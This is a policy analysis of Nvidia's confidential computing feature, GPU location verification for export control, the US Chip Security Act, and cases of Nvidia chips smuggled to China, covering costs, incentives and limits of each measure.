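The GPU calculates about as fast in protected mode as in normal mode, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction from the CPU to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in protected mode and 3.45 in normal mode. In one test, a widely used program for running models sent about 185 instructions for each step of the answer, so the protection added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that sends the instructions together avoids most of this delay.

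The losses of 34–39% have a related cause. In protected mode, standard software leaves the GPU idle while the machine copies each new token back to the CPU. Adapted software makes these copies in the background. The size of a customer's loss therefore depends heavily on its software, and the adapted versions were not yet standard in mid-2026.

The slowdown is also smaller for longer answers. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its speed with 256-token answers and only 1–4% with 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and much less while they generate each token, so a longer answer spreads the overhead over more work.

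Protection slows training more, because the GPUs exchange data throughout and better software can't eliminate the time needed to encrypt it. In the B200 test, each training step took 13% longer, so a 100-day run would take 113 days. Asad and Grunseid used only one server, but developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs in many servers. On Blackwell, protected mode blocks the fastest route between GPUs in different servers, so the slowdown in a large training run could be considerably greater. Rubin may reduce the problem, because its protected area covers nine times as many GPUs.

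Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on rented GPUs. If protection slows them by 3%, the bank has to spend about $300,000 more to get the same work done, and if it slows them by 17%, about $2 million more. Wang and colleagues advise customers with a similar machine to start by reserving 15–25% more capacity. The lowest figures come from Nvidia and from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai. Both companies probably gain if buyers think the feature is cheap. But Asad and Grunseid also published the worst result in the table and explained how to reproduce it, which makes their low figures more believable.

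### Who wants secrecy, and why

Banks, hospitals and government agencies hold data that they may not be able to hand to a cloud company. Fortanix (2025), which sells security software for Nvidia's chips, says such customers have to choose between using AI quickly and complying with the rules on their data. Fortanix has a commercial interest in saying this, but large companies behave as if it were true. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) reports that some big users now insist that AI providers keep none of their data, or run models on servers with no outside connection. For these customers, losing a few percent of performance is a small drawback compared with doing without the best models.

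A survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it, according to VentureBeat. The 18% is the more useful figure because the group exists to promote the technology and a pilot may not lead to production use.

AI developers want the feature for a different reason, which is to protect their models' weights. Weights can be very expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them gets the whole model. A developer that needs more computing power than its own data centres can supply has to put its weights on other companies' machines. Nvidia launched a version for this situation, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site Sina. With it, a developer controls a whole server in someone else's data centre. SpaceXAI uses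 Nvidia's feature to protect models that it places on customers' premises with Dell. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why demand for security differs among four markets. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so they ask for more security. Consumers often can't tell how safe a product is, and part of the risk falls on other people. The fourth market is a company's internal use of its own AI, which outsiders can barely see. More of an AI company's customers will demand protection if it earns most of its money from businesses and governments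 rather than consumers.

Apple is a partial exception among companies that sell to consumers. It runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone on a service called Private Cloud Compute, which it began extending to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres in June 2026. iPhone owners can't inspect a data centre, so Apple does the checking for them and uses the promise of privacy to sell phones. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, in addition to using confidential computing, the company keeps a permanent record of all the hardware in the service, publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, and bases attestation of the most sensitive parts on at least two independent vendors, so that one compromised vendor can't fake the result.

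Internal use is harder to judge. A developer that uses a new model only for its own research has no customer asking for security, though it still loses money if somebody steals the weights. In the test for safety features, *v* is zero, so only *a*, the developer's own avoidable loss, can justify the cost. That loss may be large enough to justify encryption, but it gives the developer no reason to let outsiders check what it is doing.

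### Harder theft

Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud company's employee, or a hacker who has broken into its systems, to copy a model's weights. The developer pays for this security to protect its business, but the security also protects people whom a thief might have harmed with the stolen model.

How much confidential computing reduces the risk of stolen model weights depends on the developer's other machines. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support the feature. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can look for the least secure chip that has it, so protecting 80% of a developer's chips may reduce the risk by much less than 80%. Confidential computing also does little against an employee with legitimate access to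 the weights, and a developer that finds protected training too slow may leave the weights exposed until training ends.

Confidential computing can also encourage developers to put their models in more places. Suppose a developer keeps a model at five sites, each with a 1% chance of theft in a year, for a total risk of about 5%. If confidential computing cuts the chance at each site to 0.2%, the total falls to about 1%. But if the developer then feels safe enough to use 30 sites, the total rises to about 6%. The extra sites let more people use the model, but an estimate of the safety effect should include the risk they add. Nvidia advertises Confidential Bare Metal as a way for developers to expand across cloud companies around the world, so the number of sites will probably grow.

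### Proof of what a chip runs

The second public benefit may prove more important, though few customers buy the feature for it. Attestation lets an outsider check which software a chip has loaded without trusting the chip's owner. Regulators or foreign governments could use it to check whether a developer is following a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, examines how this might work.

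Confidential computing can let a government test a model's safety without seeing the developer's weights or showing the developer its test questions. The government may want to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass. Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. They then send the questions and the weights, encrypted, to a protected area that runs only that program. The result comes with a signature showing which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

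Another use is a workload certificate, a signed statement from a chip about how it produced a result. A certificate could confirm, for example, that a developer trained a model with particular code and data. Programmers have built a limited version and published its code. But a developer could run a forbidden experiment without asking for a certificate. To rule this out, a chip would have to record everything it runs and prevent its owner from turning the recording off, which today's confidential computing doesn't do.

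### Work that the cloud provider cannot see

The same secrecy protects customers doing something dangerous. If a criminal group prepares a cyberattack in a protected area, the cloud company can't read its instructions, its model or the results, and may never find a reason to close the account. Nvidia's performance tools also stop recording detailed GPU activity in protected mode, because the records could leak a customer's secrets. Baker and colleagues expect cloud providers to detect some violations of AI rules sooner than an international inspector would, so it would matter if providers could see less of what their customers do.

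How much visibility cloud companies lose depends on how closely they look at their customers' work now. Even with confidential computing, they know who pays the bill, how many chips each customer rents and roughly how hard the chips are working. That is enough to spot an unknown customer who rents 20,000 GPUs for three months, but not a small group that rents eight GPUs to run a downloaded model.

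That group also shows that how the benefit compares with the harm depends on the user. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so protecting them from theft does nothing for the public, and the secrecy only hides what the group does. When a developer such as Anthropic runs its own secret model, the benefit is much larger. The harm is also smaller, because the developer controls the software in the protected area and can still screen users' requests there.

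Attestation could restore some of the cloud provider's visibility. The provider could refuse to start a protected workload unless the customer's software included an agreed monitoring program that would send out only alerts. Companies already buy tools to watch their own AI agents, such as Nvidia's DOCA Argus (Nvidia, 2026). But few customers who pay for secrecy would volunteer for a monitor that reports to their cloud provider, and a provider that insisted on one could lose them to a competitor that didn't.

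### A chip owner who wants to cheat

A bank that buys confidential computing wants protection from the company that operates the machine. The bank wants the feature to work, and it chooses the software and holds the keys. The public often needs protection from the chip's own user or owner instead, such as a developer that secretly trains a dangerous model after promising not to. Such an owner can leave the feature switched off.

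If a rule required confidential computing to stay on, the chips' owner could attack the hardware. A cloud company also has physical access to the machines its customers use, but reading one bank's records would put its whole business at risk. A government that wanted to break a treaty in secret would have more to gain, and it could spend years on the attack and ruin as many chips as it needed to. The feature may therefore be far too weak for an inspector to rely on, even if it is good enough for a bank.

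Customers won't pay enough to close that gap. Suppose the basic feature costs Nvidia $50 per chip and customers will pay $400 more for a chip that has it, so Nvidia adds it. Making the chip secure against its owner costs another $300 and benefits outsiders by $500, but adds only $20 to what customers will pay. Nvidia stops at the basic version, and society misses a net gain of $220 per chip. The $20 may be too high, since some buyers would pay less for a chip that could be used to check on them.

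Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts. Several who work on security were pessimistic about the industry's habits. One said it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Others said that companies rarely invite leading security laboratories to attack their products before selling them. Several recommended a separate region of the chip used only for security, because a simpler design is easier to protect. Nvidia's GPUs instead use a processor that also does other work. Researchers have published weaknesses in hardware security features from several major companies, including features that support confidential computing.

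The remark about performance is one anonymous expert's opinion, and Nvidia's behaviour since then supports only part of it. Nvidia sells a feature that makes its chips slower, and it has worked with the developers of AI software to reduce the slowdown. It advertises the result as security that "won't slow you down", which suggests that its customers still care a lot about speed. Companies seem willing to trade some speed for security when customers want it, and customers ask for protection against operators.

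Commercial demand may still raise the general standard of security. Baker and colleagues note that iPhones were fairly easy to unlock against Apple's wishes in the early 2010s, while the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. Apple is also giving outside researchers access to working machines in its cloud service and paying them for the flaws they find. Some of their findings about Nvidia's chips could help inspectors as well as iPhone owners.

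But some flaws are in the silicon, and the company can't fix them after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also note that if the same chip does the AI work and checks it, any improvement to the checks could delay the whole product. One alternative, among several hardware-enabled mechanisms that researchers have proposed, is to put the checks in separate devices attached to the servers. An inspector could add some of these devices to existing machines without slowing the next generation of chips. A bank would have no use for one, so governments or the AI developers under inspection would probably have to pay.

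## Location checks on exported Nvidia chips

Location verification lets an outsider check that a chip is where its seller or licence says it should be. Buyers have much less reason to want it than confidential computing, which customers such as banks pay for and want to work. US export law bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, and smugglers have taken some there through other countries. Location checks could help the government catch smugglers, but honest customers would also have to let somebody track their equipment.

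In 2025 Nvidia declined to support a bill that would make location checks on exported chips mandatory. In November 2026 it announced that it would require the checks for some foreign customers.

### How a reply's delay limits distance

GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

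1. A trusted server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does for attestation, and sends the signature back. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the signature in advance.
3. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and works out how far away the chip could be.

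Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, and a reply can't travel through the fibre any faster. The signal has to go there and back, so if the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the distance between the landmark and the chip is at most

100 km × *t*.

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. If a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark there in that time, it is not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km away. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is only about 140 km away. To do that, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds.

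Real replies are slower than the limit because cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays account for 6 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond reply, the chip is at most 400 km away, but the reply time alone shows only that it is within 1,000 km. Delays always make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner who slows the reply on purpose can make a chip in a permitted location look suspicious but can't make a distant one look near.

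The calculation assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave relays could in principle reply faster. To allow for this, an inspector would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out China in the Kuala Lumpur example.

Checks from several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles of fibre and back, so this accuracy requires a landmark close to the data centre and very little other delay. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough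 to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

The method looks cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that Nvidia could update its chips' firmware for less than $1 million, and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary servers in Google's cloud, so the system might not need many new machines.

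### What a location check leaves open

A valid reply shows where the chip's key is. If someone extracted the key, they could send the chip to China and leave a small computer near the landmark to send replies in its place. Every chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for each one. This might be too much trouble for a trader with a few dozen GPUs, but a government would have the resources to do it.

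Smugglers can easily avoid a location check by disconnecting the chip from the internet. An inspector can't locate a chip that is offline, and chips also go offline for legitimate reasons such as repairs. Suppose a seller has 100,000 chips abroad, smugglers have taken 200 of them and keep them offline, and about 1,000 others are offline on the day of the check. Only one in six offline chips is smuggled. If 900 of the legitimate chips are back online a month later, two-thirds of those still offline are smuggled, and an investigation looks more worthwhile. A location rule therefore also needs to specify how long a chip may stay offline before somebody visits the site.

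A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every check. The check doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working either. It can only alert the seller and the government, who may then refuse the buyer any more chips or prosecute the people involved. That threat means little to a shell company that has already disappeared, but more to a cloud company that wants next year's chips. Chips that reached China before the firmware update are unlikely to get it.

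### The Chip Security Act

Republican U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

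Under Cotton's bill, the industry might also get "increased flexibility in export controls" in return for location checks, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. A House version followed a week later, with four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, according to U.S. Congress records.

The requirement soon became looser. A July 2025 draft, published as the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the deadline to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The new wording leaves room for audits, which can help secure a chip without being part of it. The draft lists audits and written certifications as options alongside pings, which are messages that a chip has to answer.

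In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with the same deadline and a similar choice. The vote was 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips, which gave the bill new urgency (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

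The confidence provided by the committee's version would depend on what Commerce chooses to require. Commerce could require pings, but it could also accept a "legal attestation", which is a signed promise from the buyer and is unrelated to attestation by a chip. A shell company could easily sign one.

Site inspections are better evidence, but the committee's text calls only for "periodic" ones. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors come unannounced or at short notice. She has no legal training and describes her reading as quick, but this point doesn't depend on legal expertise. A chip owner would probably borrow GPUs for the day to replace missing ones. Inspectors would catch this if they recorded each chip's signed identity rather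 than just counting boxes.

Rehman also objects that some of the deadlines fall after she expects very powerful AI to arrive. She assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them. The timing is consistent with this, since industry groups complained to the committee in the same month as the July draft, but the sponsors may also have accepted that 180 days was too short. Changing a chip's design usually takes two or three years. A firmware update is much quicker, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks six months could be enough.

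The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in May that the bill would cost private companies less than its threshold for an expensive mandate, which is a little over $200 million a year. This is only a rough upper limit because the office did not know which methods Commerce would choose. But it covers audits as well as trackers, and it is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text they filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline and called for "reliable verification" of whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July China called the plan to add this and two other chip bills a threat to global supply chains. Senator Tim Scott,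 the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, approved it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

House leaders released the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026. It would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the tracking measure as the Chip Security Act. As of 9 December, the bill was going to the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

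### Backdoors, kill switches and the Clipper chip

A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's security, and a kill switch lets someone disable the product remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator asked Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. Nvidia answered in August with a public statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company denied that its chips had any such features and argued that no chip should.

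Nvidia argued that a hidden control works for anyone who discovers it, including criminals and hostile governments. The company said software for finding a lost phone is different because the phone's owner can choose whether to use it.

It also recalled the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that agencies with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design. Each call carried a block of data that agencies needed to find the key, but the block was protected only by a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake blocks until one passed the check, then use the encryption without giving the agencies access. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

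The comparison with the Clipper chip is weak in one respect, since Clipper gave the government access to people's conversations, while a location check reveals only a chip's identity and rough position. It doesn't need a backdoor or a kill switch. Nvidia's GPUs already sign messages for confidential computing, so the check adds less to the hardware than Clipper did.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that the chips power, both in the United States and in allied countries. Firmware that answers outside messages may contain bugs that attackers can exploit. A database showing where the world's AI chips are would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Good engineering can reduce the first risk, and limits on what the government stores can reduce the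 second, but some of each would remain. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper is a further warning for supporters of location checks, because it helped the people the government wanted to monitor.

Supporters reply that the bill doesn't contain what critics are attacking. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read to require features that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

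This answers most of the objection to the later text, but the group goes too far when it writes that the act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. The clause prevents Commerce from using the act to demand a kill switch. It doesn't stop a company from adding one, or Congress from requiring one later. The critics' fear was also more reasonable in May 2025, because Cotton's first text had no such clause. It also required Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would include disabling them.

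Some supporters want to go further. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the House version, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under that bill, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and could not connect until somebody had verified them. Foreign customers would probably not be reassured that a chip would be denied permission to run rather than switched off.

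### What Nvidia said in public and in private

The chip industry's other complaint was that location checks might not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other industry groups called the bill's requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any law passed. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

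Foster gave a different account in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review that Newsroom America summarises. He said Nvidia's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and told him the company could do what the bill required.

| Date | Speaker | Position | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nvidia | Chips should have no backdoors or kill switches | Public statement |
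| March 2026 | Semiconductor Industry Association | Tracking mandates are "potentially infeasible" | Public opposition to the bill |
| Before November 2026 | Nvidia's representatives, according to Foster | "yeah, of course we can do this" | Private technical discussions |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia | Some foreign cloud companies must use a tool that verifies location | Public announcement |

The evidence for the private remark is thin. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also sponsors the bill, so he benefits if people think it is practical.

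Even if he remembers the conversation accurately, Nvidia and the association may not have contradicted each other. The association speaks for many chip companies, and some of their chips may lack features that Nvidia's GPUs have. The bill also allows several methods, so "this" could have meant audits and declarations rather than pings. An engineer who says a company can build a feature also isn't promising that it will stop a determined smuggler.

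Other evidence supports Foster on the basic technology. Transformer reported in 2025 that, according to Nvidia, its GPUs could already gather the necessary data. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already have the key the method needs built in.

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Google's system shows that a company can track very many chips, but Google owns both the chips and the buildings. A smuggler who controls the machine, the network and perhaps the whole data centre has far more ways to interfere. Nobody had publicly tested location checks at large scale against such an opponent, so the association had better grounds for calling them "untested" than "infeasible".

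### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free and optional tool, in December 2025, and presented it mainly as a way for customers to manage their equipment. A company with GPUs in several data centres could see them all in one place, spot failing hardware and use the chips' signatures to check that nobody had tampered with them. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether this could prevent smuggling.

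According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence assesses location from data the server reports about itself and from its communication delay. The delay is more useful because the server's owner can change the reported data but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export law. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to confirm that the chips are still there.

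The requirement covers only cloud providers, which leaves out universities, manufacturers and other companies that run their own GPUs. A smuggler can set up a shell company that claims to be any of these. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, about 2.5% of the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' calculation of replacement costs, and the H100 is only one of Nvidia's products. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

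In August 2025 Nvidia defended location software on phones because the owner could choose whether to use it. Neoclouds outside the United States that want Nvidia's chips will no longer be able to choose whether to use Nvidia's location software, although they will still run it themselves, and Nvidia has published the code for anyone to inspect.

### Cost, trust or the threat of law?

Location checks were already inexpensive, so a fall in their cost can't explain the change. Nvidia had already built Fleet Intelligence and offered it free to customers for almost a year. Spread over a million exported chips, landmarks cost an estimated $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

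Distrust among foreign customers could cost Nvidia much more than the landmarks. If a chip sells for $30,000 at a gross margin of 75%, each sale brings in $22,500 of gross profit. If tracking drives away one foreign buyer in a hundred, Nvidia loses an average of $225 per exported chip, at least 18 times the cost of the landmarks. In the test for safety features, this loss is part of *c*, which includes lost sales.

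While chips are scarce, Nvidia can find another buyer for a chip that a distrustful customer refuses, so it loses little money in the short run. The greater danger is that foreign buyers invest in Chinese alternatives, such as Huawei's chips, and stay with them after the shortage ends. A US law requiring tracking would stop buyers from avoiding it by switching to AMD, but not by switching to Huawei. However, Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and quantity.

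By November 2026 some foreign customers had a new reason to accept tracking, though nothing suggests that they had become less suspicious. That month BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new rules would slow sales to honest customers, but he was happy to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

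The licence rule therefore meant that location checks, which customers had reason to dislike, might help them get chips. In the test, it raised both *v*, what customers will pay, and *a*, Nvidia's own avoidable loss. If location checks make BIS five percentage points more likely to approve a sale that brings in $22,500 per chip, they are worth up to $1,125 per chip to Nvidia, five times the loss from distrust in the example above. The shortage reduces this figure too, since Nvidia could instead sell the chip in a country where no licence is required.

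The timing also suggests government pressure. ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) notes that Nvidia made its announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due in Congress. Lawmakers were already deciding whether to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. Nvidia was also under closer scrutiny because of reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of a company under government investigation for smuggling. Nvidia said its board had set up a committee that month to oversee export controls.

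It is hard to tell how much the bill itself mattered, because so much happened within a few weeks and Nvidia had already begun to act earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Commercial pressure could have produced such a rule, but mainly through fear of what the government might do, since smuggling damages Nvidia's reputation with the government that licenses its exports. There is little sign that Nvidia would have required location checks without that fear.

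Nvidia may also gain by acting before it is legally required to. If the Chip Security Act passes in a form close to the committee's version, the Commerce Department will have to decide which methods count as reliable. Nvidia's own tool, which already runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, would be an easy choice, and Nvidia would probably prefer it to surprise inspections or a system that someone else controls.

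## Nvidia chips diverted to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Prosecutors say that smugglers have nevertheless sent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips there, mostly inside servers that other companies built and sold. Location checks can reveal that an exported chip has moved, but they don't change who profits from the diversion. Nvidia earns the same margin on a chip whether or not it is later diverted to China.

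### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's supply chain to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes his account. Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build servers and sell them to data centres and cloud companies. Huang said chips leak out at several points along the way.

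Each seller needs to know whether its buyer can pay, but has much less reason to ask what the buyer will do next. Nvidia knows which server maker ordered its chips. The server maker knows the company named on the order and the delivery address. If that company is a reseller, it may be the only one that knows who buys the servers next. A cloud company knows who pays for an account, but the account holder may be renting for somebody else. All four companies could be honest and check their own buyers without any of them learning who uses the chips.

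Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about the people who rent computing power from cloud companies. Huang replied that "obviously they're not my customers" and called identifying the end users a real problem, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Export law gives sellers some reason to ask about their buyers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, summarised the rules in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Whether a sale is illegal often depends on what the seller knew about the buyer and the destination. If a seller sees a "red flag", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and goes ahead without an explanation, the government may treat it as having known. A seller that deliberately avoids learning about problems with a sale can face a larger penalty.

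Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which location checks don't prevent. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) notes that ByteDance and Alibaba already had access to large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

### Charges, guilty pleas and press reports

Public evidence of smuggling ranges from guilty pleas to newspaper reports of official suspicions. The table combines the cases in Warren's letter with Yang's (2026) report, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

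| Alleged diversion | Value | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 chips that smugglers exported or tried to export | $160 million | Guilty pleas from one businessman and his company |
| GPUs sent through Malaysia and Thailand | Millions of dollars | Arrests in November 2025 |
| Servers from Super Micro | About $510 million | Charges, with no trial yet |
| Servers with banned chips that a Chinese AI company disclosed to the Chinese authorities | $92 million | Press report |
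| Chips sent to Alibaba through a Thai company | Not stated | Press report of US suspicions |
| Chips at blacklisted Chinese universities | Not stated | Press report based on records |

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty before the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025.

The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. On 8 December they added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the case. They allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and helped coordinate their shipment to China (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Shao faces up to 30 years in prison, but he and one of the earlier defendants are fugitives. Liaw is awaiting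 trial.

*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) gives a figure of $2.5 billion, about five times the $510 million in Warren's letter. The larger figure may, for example, include all the servers that the defendants ordered, and the smaller one only those that prosecutors can trace to China.

Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The alleged scheme also used dummy servers in place of the real ones when US inspectors visited. Checking each GPU's signed identity would have exposed the dummies.

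The prosecutions probably cover only part of the smuggling. At $30,000 per GPU, $510 million would buy at most 17,000, but AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips to China in 2024 alone. A report by Culper Research, which Warren also cites, claims that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, through both smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short seller, so it makes money if Nvidia's shares fall.

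### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. All three defendants are individuals, and the allegations about Megaspeed remain unproven.

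The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and in November 2026 the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Nvidia therefore kept selling to Megaspeed for at least five months after Commerce's inquiry began, though it may not have known about the inquiry. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

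Warren told the Senate hearing that Huang had once claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, and that some had reportedly turned up at a data centre project in Shanghai. Huang could have believed his claim and been wrong, because a count of machines is weak evidence if smugglers can fill a room with dummies.

### What a seller gains by not asking

Suppose a company can sell $1 billion of chips, at a 70% margin, to a buyer that it thinks is a smuggler. The sale earns $700 million. If there is a 10% chance that the government finds out and imposes a penalty of twice the sale, the expected penalty is

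0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million.

The company gains $500 million on average. The sale is profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 35%. If that chance stays at 10%, only a penalty of more than $7 billion would make the company refuse.

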